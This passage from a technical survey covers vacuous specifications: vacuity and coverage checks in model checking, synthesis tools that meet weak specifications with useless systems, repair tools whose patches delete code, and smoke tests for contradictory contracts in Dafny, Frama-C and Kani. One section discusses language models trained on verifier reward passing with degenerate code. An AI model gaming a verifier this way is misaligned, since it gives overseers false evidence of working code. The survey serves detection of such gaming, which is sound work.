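Beer and colleagues wrote in 1997 that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

This is a report of several years' experience by one verification group, not a controlled study, and "typically" leaves open how much the share varied between designs. It also describes first runs, before engineers have corrected the early mistakes in their models. It is good evidence that experienced engineers produced vacuous passes often enough for IBM to build a tool, but it is not a sound estimate for other kinds of specification, such as Dafny contracts written by a language model.

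### Are most vacuity reports noise?

The word "always" in IBM's account has not held up well. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, describe an objection from Chechik and colleagues, who observed that engineers often see nothing wrong in the cases that a vacuity checker reports. Their example is a traffic light with the property

G(car → F green)

which requires that every approaching car eventually gets a green light. Many traffic lights simply cycle through their colours, whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light also satisfies G F green, so the checker reports that `car` does not matter. This is the third arbiter in the table again, and the light works perfectly well.

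Ben-David and Kupferman argue that the weaker property can still be appropriate even though this light satisfies a stronger one, because engineers often apply one generic set of properties to many systems. A set for traffic lights should include the version with cars, because some lights turn green only on demand. They also report that some tools show only particular kinds of vacuity, because users who see too many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones.

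The disagreement with IBM may be smaller than it looks. According to Ben-David and Kupferman, the original IBM definition did not test every part of a formula, because IBM's researchers believed that some replacements led to uninteresting results. If so, IBM's phrase "always a real problem" applied only to the parts it tested, and the complaints came after others had extended the method to every part of a formula.

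Researchers have tried to narrow the definition in several ways. Chechik and colleagues proposed reporting a property only when the environment alone guarantees it, as when the devices on a bus never make a request. Ben-David and Kupferman believe that this misses some real problems. Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah restricted attention to temporal antecedent failure, where a condition that may extend over several steps is never fulfilled. For example, a rule might cover what happens when a cancellation follows a request, in a system where no cancellation ever does. They claimed that such cases are never debatable. The traffic light would not be one of them, since cars do arrive. Another approach, proof-based vacuity, examines the proof that a model checker can produce when a property holds, to find which parts of the formula the proof used. This avoids many repeated runs of the model checker,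 but if the light cycles regardless of traffic, the proof may well not use the part of the formula about cars.

Ben-David and Kupferman prefer to keep all the reports and rank them. They calculate how likely the harder formula is to hold on a random run, where a fair coin decides at each moment whether each signal is on or off. G ¬req has probability 0, because sooner or later the coin will produce a request. G F grant has probability 1, because the coin will keep producing grants forever. A random run would almost certainly violate G ¬req, so a system that satisfies it is surprising, and G ¬req goes to the top of the list. G F grant goes to the bottom. A biased coin would give the same two probabilities, as long as both sides can come up.

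This simple ranking produces many ties, because every formula of the form G(…) has probability 0 or 1, and most properties in practice have that form. To break the ties, Ben-David and Kupferman remove the outer G and measure how much the replacement lowers the probability. The formula a → F b has probability 1. Replacing a by true gives F b, which also has probability 1, a drop of 0. Replacing b by false gives ¬a, which has probability ½, a drop of ½. The formula a → X c has probability ¾, and both replacements lower it to ½, a drop of ¼. The antecedent failure in the first formula therefore ranks highest.

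Calculating the exact probability is as hard in theory as LTL model checking, so they also give a quick estimate that treats the parts of a formula as independent. The estimate gives p ∧ ¬p a probability of ¼, although the true value is 0. They argue that such errors are often helpful, because they tend to occur in formulas with a peculiar structure that are worth checking anyway. They support the ranking as a whole with worked examples and their own judgment of which reports matter, but did not test whether it helps engineers find more faults.

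### Inherent vacuity: checking a specification without a system

The methods so far need a system that already satisfies the specification. But designers sometimes write the specification first, and in automatic synthesis a tool then builds the system from it. In 2008, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, adapted the idea to specifications with no system present. They call a formula φ inherently vacuous if it has a part ψ that can be replaced in the most demanding way without changing the meaning of φ:

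φ ≡ ∀x. φ[ψ ← x]

For example, the formula

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

appears to distinguish between busy and idle periods. But one of the two conditions always holds, so the formula is equivalent to G F grant, and `busy` is irrelevant.

A formula can also be defined as inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent, although this one seems to allow a different part of the formula to be irrelevant in each system. Suppose that for each part of φ, there is a system that satisfies φ and in which that part matters. Placing these systems side by side gives one large system that can start in any of them. An LTL formula holds in a system if it holds on every run, so the large system also satisfies φ, and does so non-vacuously because every part matters in it. Therefore, if every system that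 satisfies φ does so vacuously, at least one part of φ must be irrelevant in all of them.

This check is also in PSPACE, so in theory it is no harder than checking whether any system can satisfy the formula. When the system must respond to inputs it does not control, both problems become much harder and can take doubly exponential time.

The check can catch a beginner's error. Someone who wants to specify that an error signal stays on forever might write

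G(error → (error U error))

where p U q means that p holds until q does. Since the error signal is already on, "until error" is satisfied immediately, and the formula is true in every system. Fisman and colleagues also consider changes that weaken a formula. If weakening some part to true leaves the meaning unchanged, that part was not excluding anything. The postcondition `r != 0 || r != 1` from the previous section is an example.

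Redundancy also occurs in professional specifications. Fisman and colleagues cite earlier work on a real hardware block with 50 formulas, where 9 formulas in a set of 17 followed from the rest. Redundant formulas do not make a specification weaker, so this does not show that anything was wrong with the block. Designers may even want to keep a redundant formula, for instance because they expect to refine the requirements for each mode of operation later. But they can still benefit from knowing that a distinction they wrote has no effect yet.

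A specification can also be too weak even when no part of it is redundant. The postcondition y ≥ 0 for absolute value passes the check because it is a single condition and excludes some outputs. A variant from Fisman and colleagues comes closer to detecting this weakness by checking whether a stricter version of the formula can still be implemented, even if its meaning is different. For example, a system can satisfy G(req → F(grant1 ∨ grant2)) by only ever giving the first kind of grant. The stricter version G(req → F grant1) can therefore be implemented, and seeing it may remind the designer that every request should get both grants. The drawback is that many specifications leave such choices open on purpose.

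### Coverage: changing the system instead of the formula

Vacuity detection checks whether every part of the specification affected the result. Researchers can also check whether every part of the system did, by changing the system and keeping the specification fixed. If the changed system still satisfies the specification, the specification does not constrain the part that changed. Researchers call this coverage, by analogy with test coverage, which measures how much of a program its tests exercise.

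Counting the lines of code executed, a natural measure of coverage for testing, would be of little use in model checking. As Ball and Kupferman explain, the model checker may visit every reachable state whether or not the property depends on it. Early work on coverage in model checking therefore borrowed from mutation testing, in which testers introduce small faults into a program and check whether the tests fail. A state counts as covered if changing the value of a variable in that state makes the specification fail. Later work used other changes, such as disabling a branch of the system.

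The sorting contract from the previous section shows how the two checks complement each other. Take the version that covers only length and order, where each element must be no larger than any element in a later position, and consider three useless programs:

- One returns an empty list, before the author adds the clause about length. One can replace "no larger than" by false and the contract still holds. This is an antecedent failure.
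- Another returns a list of zeros of the right length. Here one can drop the condition "in a later position", because every element is no larger than every other. A vacuity check would report that the condition does not matter.
- A third returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length. Now both the order of the positions and the comparison matter, and so does the length. A vacuity check finds nothing suspicious, although the program ignores the values in its input.

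A coverage check exposes the problem with the third program's contract. If the program is changed to return 0, 2, 4 and so on, it still satisfies the contract, so the contract does not determine the values in the result. The check would find the same problem if the program sorted correctly, because a version changed to add 1 to every element would still satisfy the contract. Program verifiers can derive a related measure of coverage from the proof itself.

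An uncovered part is not necessarily an error. Fisman and colleagues point out a trade-off between how abstract a specification is and how much detail it fixes, and some measures of completeness require a specification to determine the exact behaviour of every signal. The contract that lets a search function return any matching position would score poorly on such a measure.

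## What did automatic synthesis tools do with such specifications before language models?

Reactive synthesis builds a system directly from its specification. The engineer writes temporal-logic formulas like those used in model checking, but supplies no design to check. A tool constructs a system that satisfies the formulas or reports that none exists. The search is exact, and the formulas are its only information about the engineer's purpose. It can still produce useless systems, so the problem can arise without learning or an intention to cheat.

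### Synthesis as a game

The tools treat the task as an endless game between the system and its environment. At every step the environment chooses the inputs, such as requests, and the system chooses the outputs, such as grants. The system wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification. An implementation is a winning strategy, a rule for choosing outputs that wins whatever the environment does. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that only the inputs are unknown in model checking, while in synthesis the system is unknown too.

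Any winning strategy will do, including one that ignores the inputs. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, give the example of an arbiter with two clients:

G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) ∧ G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G(r2 → F g2)

An arbiter for two clients must never grant both access at once, and it must eventually grant every request. A solution that waits for requests and answers them meets this specification, and so does one that ignores requests and alternates between the two grants forever.

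If a specification is too strong, the tool reports that no system can satisfy it, and may also provide a strategy the environment can use to defeat any system. If it is too weak, the tool returns a system and gives no warning. Reading that system may not help much in finding the weakness. In one comparison from Kress-Gazit and Torfah, a handwritten arbiter for three clients consists of three `if` statements in a loop, while the synthesized one has 15 numbered states and is hard to follow.

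### Winning by breaking an assumption

Many specifications are impossible to satisfy without assumptions about the environment. Suppose an outside signal determines when the arbiter may give grants. If the environment never turns that signal on, no arbiter can answer a request. The engineer therefore adds the assumption that the signal comes on infinitely often, and the specification takes the form

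assumptions → guarantees

The system now wins every run on which an assumption fails.

A Dafny contract has the same logical form, but its precondition concerns only the state before the method starts, so nothing the method does can make it false. The assumptions of a reactive system cover the whole run, including how the environment responds to the system's outputs, so the system may be able to make them false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

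Their formal example is

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

Here p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never holds. The assumptions are that requests keep coming and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before making another. The guarantee is that each request gets a grant at the next step. A controller that never grants anything is correct under this specification. After the first request, the environment must either make a second one, which breaks the waiting assumption, or stay silent forever, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming.

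### The two robots

Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, describe a controller for a robot that shares a workspace with a second robot. The controlled robot should travel back and forth between the lower-left and lower-right cells. The specification contains these rules:

- Assumption: the second robot never moves into the cell that the controlled robot currently occupies.
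- Assumption: if the robots are next to each other and the controlled robot stays where it is, the second robot eventually moves.
- Guarantee: the controlled robot never moves into the cell that the second robot is moving into.
- Guarantee: the controlled robot keeps visiting both corners.

The assumption that the second robot eventually moves is a liveness assumption, which requires something to happen but sets no deadline. It is meant to prevent a standoff in which each robot waits for the other.

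The controller can use it to avoid the journey. Suppose the second robot is in cell 1 and the controlled robot is in cell 5.

1. The controller moves its robot to cell 4, which leaves the second robot unable to avoid getting stuck.
2. The controlled robot stays next to it and does not move again. The second robot may not enter the occupied cell, so it cannot get out.
3. The liveness assumption requires the second robot to move eventually. It never does, so the assumption is false on this run.
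4. The implication is therefore true, and the controller no longer has to visit either corner.

The controller has to keep the other robot trapped, since the assumption might hold after all if its own robot drove away. The rule against collisions also still applies in the version of synthesis that Ehlers and Raman use, but a stationary robot easily satisfies it.

They found these positions by adding G F false to the guarantees, which requires something impossible to happen infinitely often. No system can meet that guarantee, so if the system can still win from a position, it must be able to force a violation of an assumption from there. They repaired the specification by counting the liveness assumption as satisfied whenever the robot is in the top row. The repaired specification could still be met, and the system could no longer force a violation from any position. A controller that works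 under this weaker assumption also works under the original one. The original specification therefore already had a solution that did not rely on violating an assumption, but it did not require the tool to choose that solution.

In another of Ehlers and Raman's examples, the controller can avoid its task even without a broken assumption. A delivery robot must eventually visit a target area whenever it receives a signal to move, and the environment may send that signal only after the controller has announced that it is ready. The engineer forgot to require the controller ever to announce this, so a controller that never does satisfies the specification without making any deliveries. The controller could tolerate five faults in the robot's movement when the layout should have allowed only one, which hinted at the problem. A separate check found that the specification was satisfiable even with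 the "ready" signal permanently off.

### Changing what counts as winning

Engineers can rule out some of these strategies by changing the rules of the game. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe the alternatives with small payoff tables, in which the numbers only rank the outcomes:

| Outcome | Plain implication | Guarantees always preferred | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
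| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain implication, a system gains nothing by doing its job once an assumption has failed. Their example is a flight control system that must work correctly for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When too many planes arrive, a system built from the plain implication may stop serving all of them. The second payoff column rewards it for continuing to serve planes. But it may be impossible to serve every plane on time, so the engineer must also specify which failures are worse than others, and by how much.

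Another option is to read the implication more strictly, as GR(1) does. GR(1) is a restricted class of temporal specifications for which synthesis takes much less computation than for full LTL. Under the stricter reading, the system must keep its safety guarantees (those requiring that something bad never happens) at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out the controller that never grants, because it misses a grant before the environment has broken any assumption. But if the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, the same controller still satisfies the specification, because it doesn't violate the guarantee at any particular moment. The trapped robot also satisfies the stricter reading for this reason.

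A more direct remedy is to rule out systems that prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. A tool can check in advance, by swapping the players, whether the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does. If it can, no system can force a violation. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, and their own example fails it. In that example, the environment must keep making requests but must wait for a grant each time, so it can meet its assumptions only if the system gives grants. The condition would reject this specification even though a sensible controller exists.

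Full cooperation is the other extreme, in which the tool designs the system and its environment together. The result is guaranteed to work only with that exact environment, so it is little use if another team is building the rest of the product. Assume-guarantee synthesis is a compromise. The two parts must satisfy both specifications together, and each must still satisfy its own if someone replaces the other part with any that meets that part's specification. Sometimes no solution exists. Suppose part 1 must send a pulse infinitely often but never twice in a row, and part 2 must repeat each pulse one step later and never stay silent for two steps running. The pair works if part 1 pulses at every second step. But part 1 is also allowed to pulse less often, and then part 2 cannot meet its specification. None of the approaches in the survey met all the goals that Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues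 set for a desirable system.

### Synthesizing non-vacuous systems

These rules concern the assumptions, and would not exclude the arbiter that alternates its grants. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems*, addressed that problem by building the vacuity check into the search. For each way of strengthening the formula, the new system must have at least one run that violates the stronger version. In symbols, the tool looks for a system that satisfies

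A φ ∧ E ¬φ₁ ∧ E ¬φ₂ ∧ …

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the stronger versions, A means "on every run" and E means "on some run". LTL has no way to say "on some run", so the researchers had to extend the synthesis method as well as the specification.

For the two-client arbiter, the smallest system the tool found had two states, one for each grant. It was vacuous because it ignored requests, satisfying G F g1 and G F g2 whatever the clients did. The extra conditions require a run on which the grants to client 1 eventually stop, and another on which the grants to client 2 do. Because each condition requires only one run, the next system met both but still gave client 2 grants forever when neither client made a request.

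The tool can therefore repeat the process, with each new system keeping all the informative runs of the last one and adding at least one more. With up to four states allowed, the tool found an arbiter that could not be improved further. This arbiter eventually stops giving grants to a client that stops requesting them.

To test the method, the researchers took complete specifications of three small arbiters and deleted some of the clauses. Non-vacuous synthesis from the remaining clauses produced a system that satisfied the complete specification in all three cases, after one, three and four rounds. This is encouraging, but the researchers do not claim that it will happen in general. Arbiters suit the method because almost everyone wants a grant to depend on a request. The method would also treat a traffic light that cycles regardless of traffic as defective, although many road engineers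 would find it acceptable.

The method also has no natural stopping point. Some specifications have several "least vacuous" systems, none better than the others, and some allow an endless series of larger and less vacuous ones, so the user has to decide when the result matches what they intended. The extra computation seems to be less of a problem. In a later test on 164 specifications, with an hour for each, ordinary synthesis solved only three that the non-vacuous version did not finish.

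### Patches that delete functionality

Automatic program repair had a similar problem, with tests instead of formulas as the specification. A repair tool receives a faulty program and a test suite that exposes the fault, and tries small edits until every test passes. GenProg, a prominent repair tool, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined its 414 patches and found that only 110 gave correct outputs even on the test inputs. Many of the others passed because a test script checked only that the program exited without an error code. Of the 110, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. The same was true of 37 of 44 patches from one related tool and 22 of 27 from another. Some patches removed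 a faulty security check, because the tests included a case where the check wrongly fired but none where it needed to fire. GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can do little except delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the other three.

### What carries over to language models

A language model rewarded only for passing a verifier is in a similar position to these tools, because a useless program that passes earns the same reward as a useful one. The useless program is often easier to find because it is simpler, like a controller that never grants anything or a patch that deletes the failing code.

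A stronger specification doesn't ensure that a tool can satisfy it. When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it found none. One explanation is that most correct patches were outside the range of edits GenProg could make. Likewise, a better specification can stop a language model from getting credit for useless code, but the model still has to be capable of writing the right code.

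The main difference is that a language model has information besides the acceptance criterion. It can read the task description and a method name such as `Sort`, and it has learned from a lot of code that people wrote for a purpose. Some evidence from program repair suggests that learning from human code helps. Prophet, a tool that learned from successful human patches which edits to try first, correctly repaired 14 bugs in the same set of 105. But Prophet was not a language model, and part of its advantage may have come from a wider range of possible edits. Its results also don't show whether a language model would keep what it learned from human code after training on verifier reward.

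A language model's failure to find a solution is also less informative than an exact synthesis tool's. When an exact tool reports that no system can satisfy a specification, it has proved that none exists, so adding an impossible guarantee reliably reveals positions where the system can break an assumption. A language model that fails to find a degenerate solution may have missed one that exists.

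Forced violations of assumptions matter less for this field's benchmarks, which are mostly single functions whose preconditions either hold or fail before the code runs. They would matter for a model writing a verified scheduler or network protocol, because the environment reacts to what the code does.

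## How do program verifiers detect contradictory assumptions and preconditions?

A function's assumptions may contradict each other, so that no input satisfies them. The verifier then accepts any function body without a warning. Verification engineers commonly check for this with a smoke test, in which they try to prove a false statement with the verifier. The proof should fail unless the assumptions are contradictory.

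### Asking the verifier to prove "false"

Here is the contradictory discount contract again, with one line added:

```
method Discount(price: int, percent: int) returns (p: int)
  requires percent < 0 && percent > 100
  ensures p == price - price * percent / 100
{
  assert false;
  p := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts `assert false` because the precondition is contradictory. If the engineer corrects the precondition to `0 <= percent <= 100`, Dafny rejects the assertion, and the engineer can delete it.

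Janota, Grigore and Moskal (2007), in *Reachability Analysis for Annotated Code*, set out the logic for ESC/Java2, a verifier for Java. Take some point in a program, and let N be everything the verifier may assume there: the precondition, the conditions of the branches taken so far and the postconditions of the functions already called. If several paths lead to the point, N joins their formulas with "or". An assertion f at that point can go wrong only if some state satisfies

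N ∧ ¬f

If N is a contradiction, no state satisfies it, so no assertion at that point can fail, however absurd. When the asserted condition f is `false`, the formula reduces to N, so `false` follows at that point exactly when N is contradictory. Janota and colleagues call such a point semantically unreachable because no execution that respects the contracts gets there, even if the compiled program does.

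One of their examples has the same fault as the version of `Half` without a body. A library function's postcondition requires that, for any argument of at least 10, the result equals the argument and is below 10. If a method calls the function with 11 and then returns 1/0, N includes r = 11 and r < 10 after the call, and ESC/Java2 reports no error.

Contradictions can also arise between clauses that look unrelated. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the smoke tests in WP, the Frama-C component that verifies C programs. In one example, a function should add 1 to a number in memory. Its postcondition specifies the larger number, but another clause specifies that the function changes nothing in memory. Frama-C then verifies a caller whose contract specifies a result of 42, although the result should be 1.

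### Where the tests go

Each smoke test needs its own proof attempt, so it would be wasteful to test after statements such as assignments, which can't make the next statement unreachable. Frama-C therefore places tests where a new condition can enter the proof, such as at the start of a function or loop, on each side of a branch and after a call. An ordinary `assert false` would become an assumption for the code below it and make everything there provable. To keep tests from affecting other proofs, Frama-C uses a variant of the assertion that it tries to prove but never assumes.

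Janota and colleagues reduced the number of prover queries by starting from the end of a method. If a late statement is reachable, so is every statement that all paths to it pass through, so one query can show that several statements are reachable. They ran the check on 1,890 methods of ESC/Java2's own source code. The check made 3,351 calls to the prover and took about a third of a nine-hour run.

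Tests of the precondition matter most for functions at the top of the call graph. Blanchard and colleagues point out that these functions have no verified caller that would expose a contradictory precondition. The single-function tasks in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark also have no such caller.

### Why a failed attempt doesn't prove consistency

An SMT solver can give three answers about N:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that the assumptions contradict each other;
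- "satisfiable", which means that some state meets them all;
- "unknown", which often means that the solver ran out of time.

Frama-C counts a smoke test as passed whenever the solver fails to prove a contradiction, which on complex projects is usually because it times out. Blanchard and colleagues therefore call the check a test, not a proof.

Thales verified a JavaCard virtual machine, over 7,000 lines of C, for a high-assurance security certificate. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests for this code and found 37 unreachable points. Simpler analyses found 31 of these, and the SMT solver found the other 6 with a limit of two seconds per test, but only 1 of the 6 with a limit of one second. Limits of three, five and ten seconds turned up nothing more, and a review of the code and contracts gave no reason to suspect other cases. This is decent evidence that two seconds was enough for this project,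 but it doesn't show that two seconds is enough for other contracts.

Statements with "for all" cause a different difficulty. Suppose that a precondition contains both

∀x. f(x) > 0 and ∀x. f(x) < 0

Many solvers use such a statement only after they find an expression elsewhere in the problem that matches a pattern called a trigger. If no expression of the form f(…) occurs at the start of the function, a solver that relies on triggers may never combine the two statements, and the smoke test passes even if the solver is given more time. If the body later mentions f(3), the solver gets f(3) > 0 and f(3) < 0, and it can prove anything from then on.

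All 37 unreachable points in the Thales project were intentional, because the assumptions for that version of the product ruled them out. A typical harmless case is a function that requires b > 0 but still guards against division by zero. The programmer can mark such a branch as intentionally dead, and Frama-C then proves it is unreachable and gives no warning.

Waiting for solvers to stop without an answer also takes time. The tests added about 20 minutes, or 8%, to the proof of the virtual machine. Engineers usually run them only in nightly builds and the final run.

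Smoke tests have also found real errors. They revealed contradictions in WP's library of axioms, which its developers then largely replaced with proved lemmas. Janota and colleagues found five inconsistencies in contracts for Java's standard library, all of which a set of handwritten tests had missed. They found another where a contract described a condition in an English comment, such as "is upper-case", and ESC/Java2 treated the comment as `true`. But a smoke test reports where the contradiction takes effect, which may be far from its cause. Janota and colleagues could not pinpoint the cause in 12 cases.

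### Showing an input that works

An engineer can get firmer evidence by exhibiting an input that meets the precondition. In Dafny, a small caller is enough:

```
method Example()
{
  var p := Discount(200, 20);
}
```

Dafny must prove that 20 lies between 0 and 100 before it accepts the call. `Example` has no precondition and does nothing before the call, so its own code can't introduce a contradiction that would make the proof vacuous. A verified caller therefore proves that at least one input meets the precondition, which a smoke test can't do.

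A verified call with one input shows only that the precondition permits at least one input. With the precondition `percent == 0`, the call `Discount(200, 0)` would verify, so the engineer should choose ordinary inputs that the function must handle. A verified call also doesn't rule out an impossible postcondition. The earlier call `Half(1)` verified, and the contradiction arose afterwards. A smoke test after the call checks for that too.

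A tool can also search for the input. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model checker for Rust. The engineer writes a harness, a small function that calls the code with inputs that may take any value of their type. Kani turns the harness into formulas about individual bits and looks for an execution that breaks an assertion. For a cover statement, Kani instead looks for an execution that reaches the statement and makes its condition true.

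Kani's documentation gives the example of a loop that repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two numbers from the larger. The cover statement checks whether the numbers can be 24 and 72 after more than two rounds. Kani finds such an execution and reports "satisfied". An example from Kani (2023) checks whether a 16-bit number above 27 can have a cube of 27 when the multiplication overflows and wraps around. Kani reports "unsatisfiable", meaning it has proved this impossible.

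A cover statement and a smoke test give the solver nearly the same query. Kani's *Line coverage* describes a feature that inserts `assert(false)` to test whether each line is reachable. But Kani reports a cover statement as satisfied only when it has found an execution, so a timeout can't count as success.

The engineer still has to look at the result of a cover check. According to Kani's *Cover statement*, a condition that can't be met does not by default make verification fail, because a harness may have no reason to reach the function that contains it. In the verification of Rust's standard library, Kani checks over 16,000 harnesses for every code change, so a script would have to read the results.

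### Reading the contradiction off the proof

Smoke tests and cover statements require extra queries. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, get similar information from the proofs that Dafny already performs.

To prove a goal, Dafny gives the solver the assumptions together with the negation of the goal. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", the goal follows. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that is already contradictory. Tomb and Joshi give each assumption and each goal a label v that can be true or false:

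- an assumption P becomes v ⇒ P;
- a goal P becomes v ∧ P.

They then tell the solver that every label is true, and read from the core which labels the proof used. If an assumption's label v is missing from the core, the proof also works with v false. In that case v ⇒ P holds regardless of P, so the proof did not need P. If a goal's label v is missing, the proof also works with v false, which makes v ∧ P false. The solver has therefore derived `false` from the assumptions, as in a successful smoke test, but without an extra query.

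Tomb and Joshi's main example concerns a function that should find a value between two positions in a list. With shorter names, it looks like this:

```
function {:axiom} Find(s: seq<int>, v: int, lo: int, hi: int): (pos: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < |s| && 0 <= hi < |s|
  ensures lo < pos < hi
  ensures s[pos] == v

method Caller()
{
  var s := [42, 43];
  var pos := Find(s, 47, 0, 1);
  assert s[pos] == 45;
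}
```

`Find` has no body yet, and `{:axiom}` marks its contract as one that Dafny takes on trust. The call passes the bounds 0 and 1. Both are valid positions in a list of two elements, so the precondition holds. Dafny then assumes the postcondition, which includes

0 < pos < 1

The assumptions are contradictory because no integer lies strictly between 0 and 1. Dafny therefore proves that the list contains 45 at position `pos`, although the list contains only 42 and 43. By default, Dafny reports success. With the new analysis, it warns that it used contradictory assumptions to prove both this assertion and its automatic check that `pos` is a valid position.

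The contract of `Find` is contradictory only for some inputs, so a check on the precondition alone would find nothing. With bounds 0 and 2 in a longer list, position 1 is a possible answer. No position is possible when the bounds are equal, adjacent or in the wrong order, or when the value is absent. The example has a second contradiction because the caller searches for 47, which is not in the list. No valid position satisfies `s[pos] == 47`, and the false assertion would still verify even if the author changed the bounds clause to `lo <= pos <= hi`. Dafny's *Proof dependencies* (2023), a post that introduced the feature, uses a version without the clause about the value, so the bounds are the only cause there.

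An unused assumption can also point to a missing postcondition. Tomb and Joshi take a binary search that requires a sorted list but has no postcondition. Dafny has to prove only that the code never reads outside the list, which holds whether or not the list is sorted, so the analysis reports the precondition as unnecessary. The more likely mistake is the missing postcondition, though the report taken literally suggests deleting the precondition. If the contract said that a result of −1 means the value is absent, the proof would need the list to be sorted.

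The analysis also finds unconstrained code. In the same example, no proof depends on the values in the two `return` statements, so the program could return any number and still verify. Dafny lists such statements in a log under "Unused by proof". The reader has to judge whether they should matter, since authors often leave code unspecified on purpose, such as when they only want to prove that it doesn't crash.

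### What the evaluation found

Tomb and Joshi tried the analysis on two Amazon cryptography libraries, Dafny's standard library and one private project, which together contain 22,792 proof goals. The average time per query rose by 20% to 73%, depending on the project. The median changed by between −4% and 6%, because a few very hard queries account for most of the extra time. The analysis also increased the number of failed proofs across the four projects from 6 to 28.

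Tomb and Joshi could compare the method with Boogie's smoke tests only on the private project, because those tests broke down on many of the others. (Boogie is the intermediate language into which Dafny translates programs.) The smoke tests took about 11,000 seconds, compared with 8,400 for verification with the new analysis. They produced 2,897 warnings, compared with 78, which Tomb and Joshi considered too many for developers to work through. But the comparison is better evidence about Boogie's implementation than about smoke tests in general. Boogie's warnings refer to the translated code, and Frama-C reported only 37 unreachable points on a project of industrial size.

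Across the four projects, the new analysis gave 707 warnings. Tomb and Joshi's categories account for 705 of them:

| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary preconditions and assumptions | 270 |
| Unnecessary intermediate assertions | 267 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Impossible cases in proofs or specifications | 40 |
| Deliberate proofs by contradiction | 31 |
| `assume false` | 17 |
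| Run-time tests of facts already proved | 9 |
| Dead code | 2 |

About three quarters of the warnings concern redundancy, which makes a file longer but does not make its proofs vacuous. The most serious finding was the contradiction in Dafny's own axioms about newly created objects. It affected one project, and developers have since fixed it. The analysis also found uses of `assume false`, the bypass described earlier, which programmers had added to postpone difficult proofs.

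### Are there really no false positives?

Tomb and Joshi promise warnings "without false positives" in their introduction, but in their conclusion they make exceptions for deliberate proofs by contradiction and partially unused elements. The claim is sound in a narrow logical sense, because if the core omits an assumption, a proof exists without it.

The warnings are less reliable as a sign that a developer needs to change something, since the 31 deliberate proofs by contradiction needed no change. A programmer can silence the warning for such a proof with the attribute `{:contradiction}`, but only after reading the warning. Dafny's translation to Boogie also creates some unreachable assertions, and Tomb and Joshi suppressed warnings for the kinds they had identified.

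Programmers sometimes add an assertion only to give the solver an expression, such as f(3), that matches a trigger. The analysis may classify such an assertion as unnecessary because the finished proof does not use it as a fact, but verification fails without it. Tomb and Joshi acknowledge this but do not report how many of the 267 assertions reported as unnecessary are of this kind.

The method can also miss contradictions. Suppose a program assumes x > 10 and x < 5 and then asserts x > 3. The solver may prove the assertion from x > 10 alone. The core then includes the goal, so Dafny doesn't report a contradiction. Tomb and Joshi suggest minimising cores, because solvers often return larger ones than necessary, but this core is already minimal. A smoke test at the same point would find the contradiction. Dafny might still report x < 5 as unnecessary if no other proof uses it.

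It therefore makes sense to read the cores first and then run smoke tests where no problem showed up in the cores. Simmonds, Davies and colleagues (2007) did something similar for hardware in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*. They called the information in the core "very incomplete", used it to settle the easy cases, and ran the ordinary vacuity check on the rest.

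### What current tools offer

GNATprove verifies SPARK, a subset of the Ada language for critical software. AdaCore's *Miscellaneous warnings reported by GNATprove* lists a warning for a precondition that is "statically False". GNATprove can also use its provers to look for unreachable branches and for preconditions, postconditions and assumptions that are always false.

Alloy is a language for models that consist only of constraints, with no program. A claim about a model passes if no example satisfies the constraints and violates the claim. When the constraints contradict each other, no example satisfies them, so every claim passes. Tomb and Joshi cite work by Torlak and colleagues that used unsatisfiable cores to calculate which parts of an Alloy model a result covers. An engineer can use such a core to find which constraints conflict.

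| Tool | How it looks for contradictions | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Cores of existing proofs | Turn on the warnings and mark deliberate contradictions |
| Frama-C | Smoke tests | Turn on the tests and mark intentional dead code |
| GNATprove | Warnings, some of them based on proof | Read the warnings or treat them as errors |
| Kani | Search for an execution | Write cover statements and read their results |
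| Alloy | Cores of the constraints | Inspect the constraints in the core |

A benchmark or training process that records only whether the verifier accepted a file could easily lose this information. The fix is simple in Dafny and GNATprove. Dafny's *Releases* describes a change that makes warnings block a build unless the user explicitly allows them, so a vacuous proof can count as a failure once the user turns on the check for contradictions. GNATprove has an option to treat warnings as errors.

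### Consistent contracts that say too little

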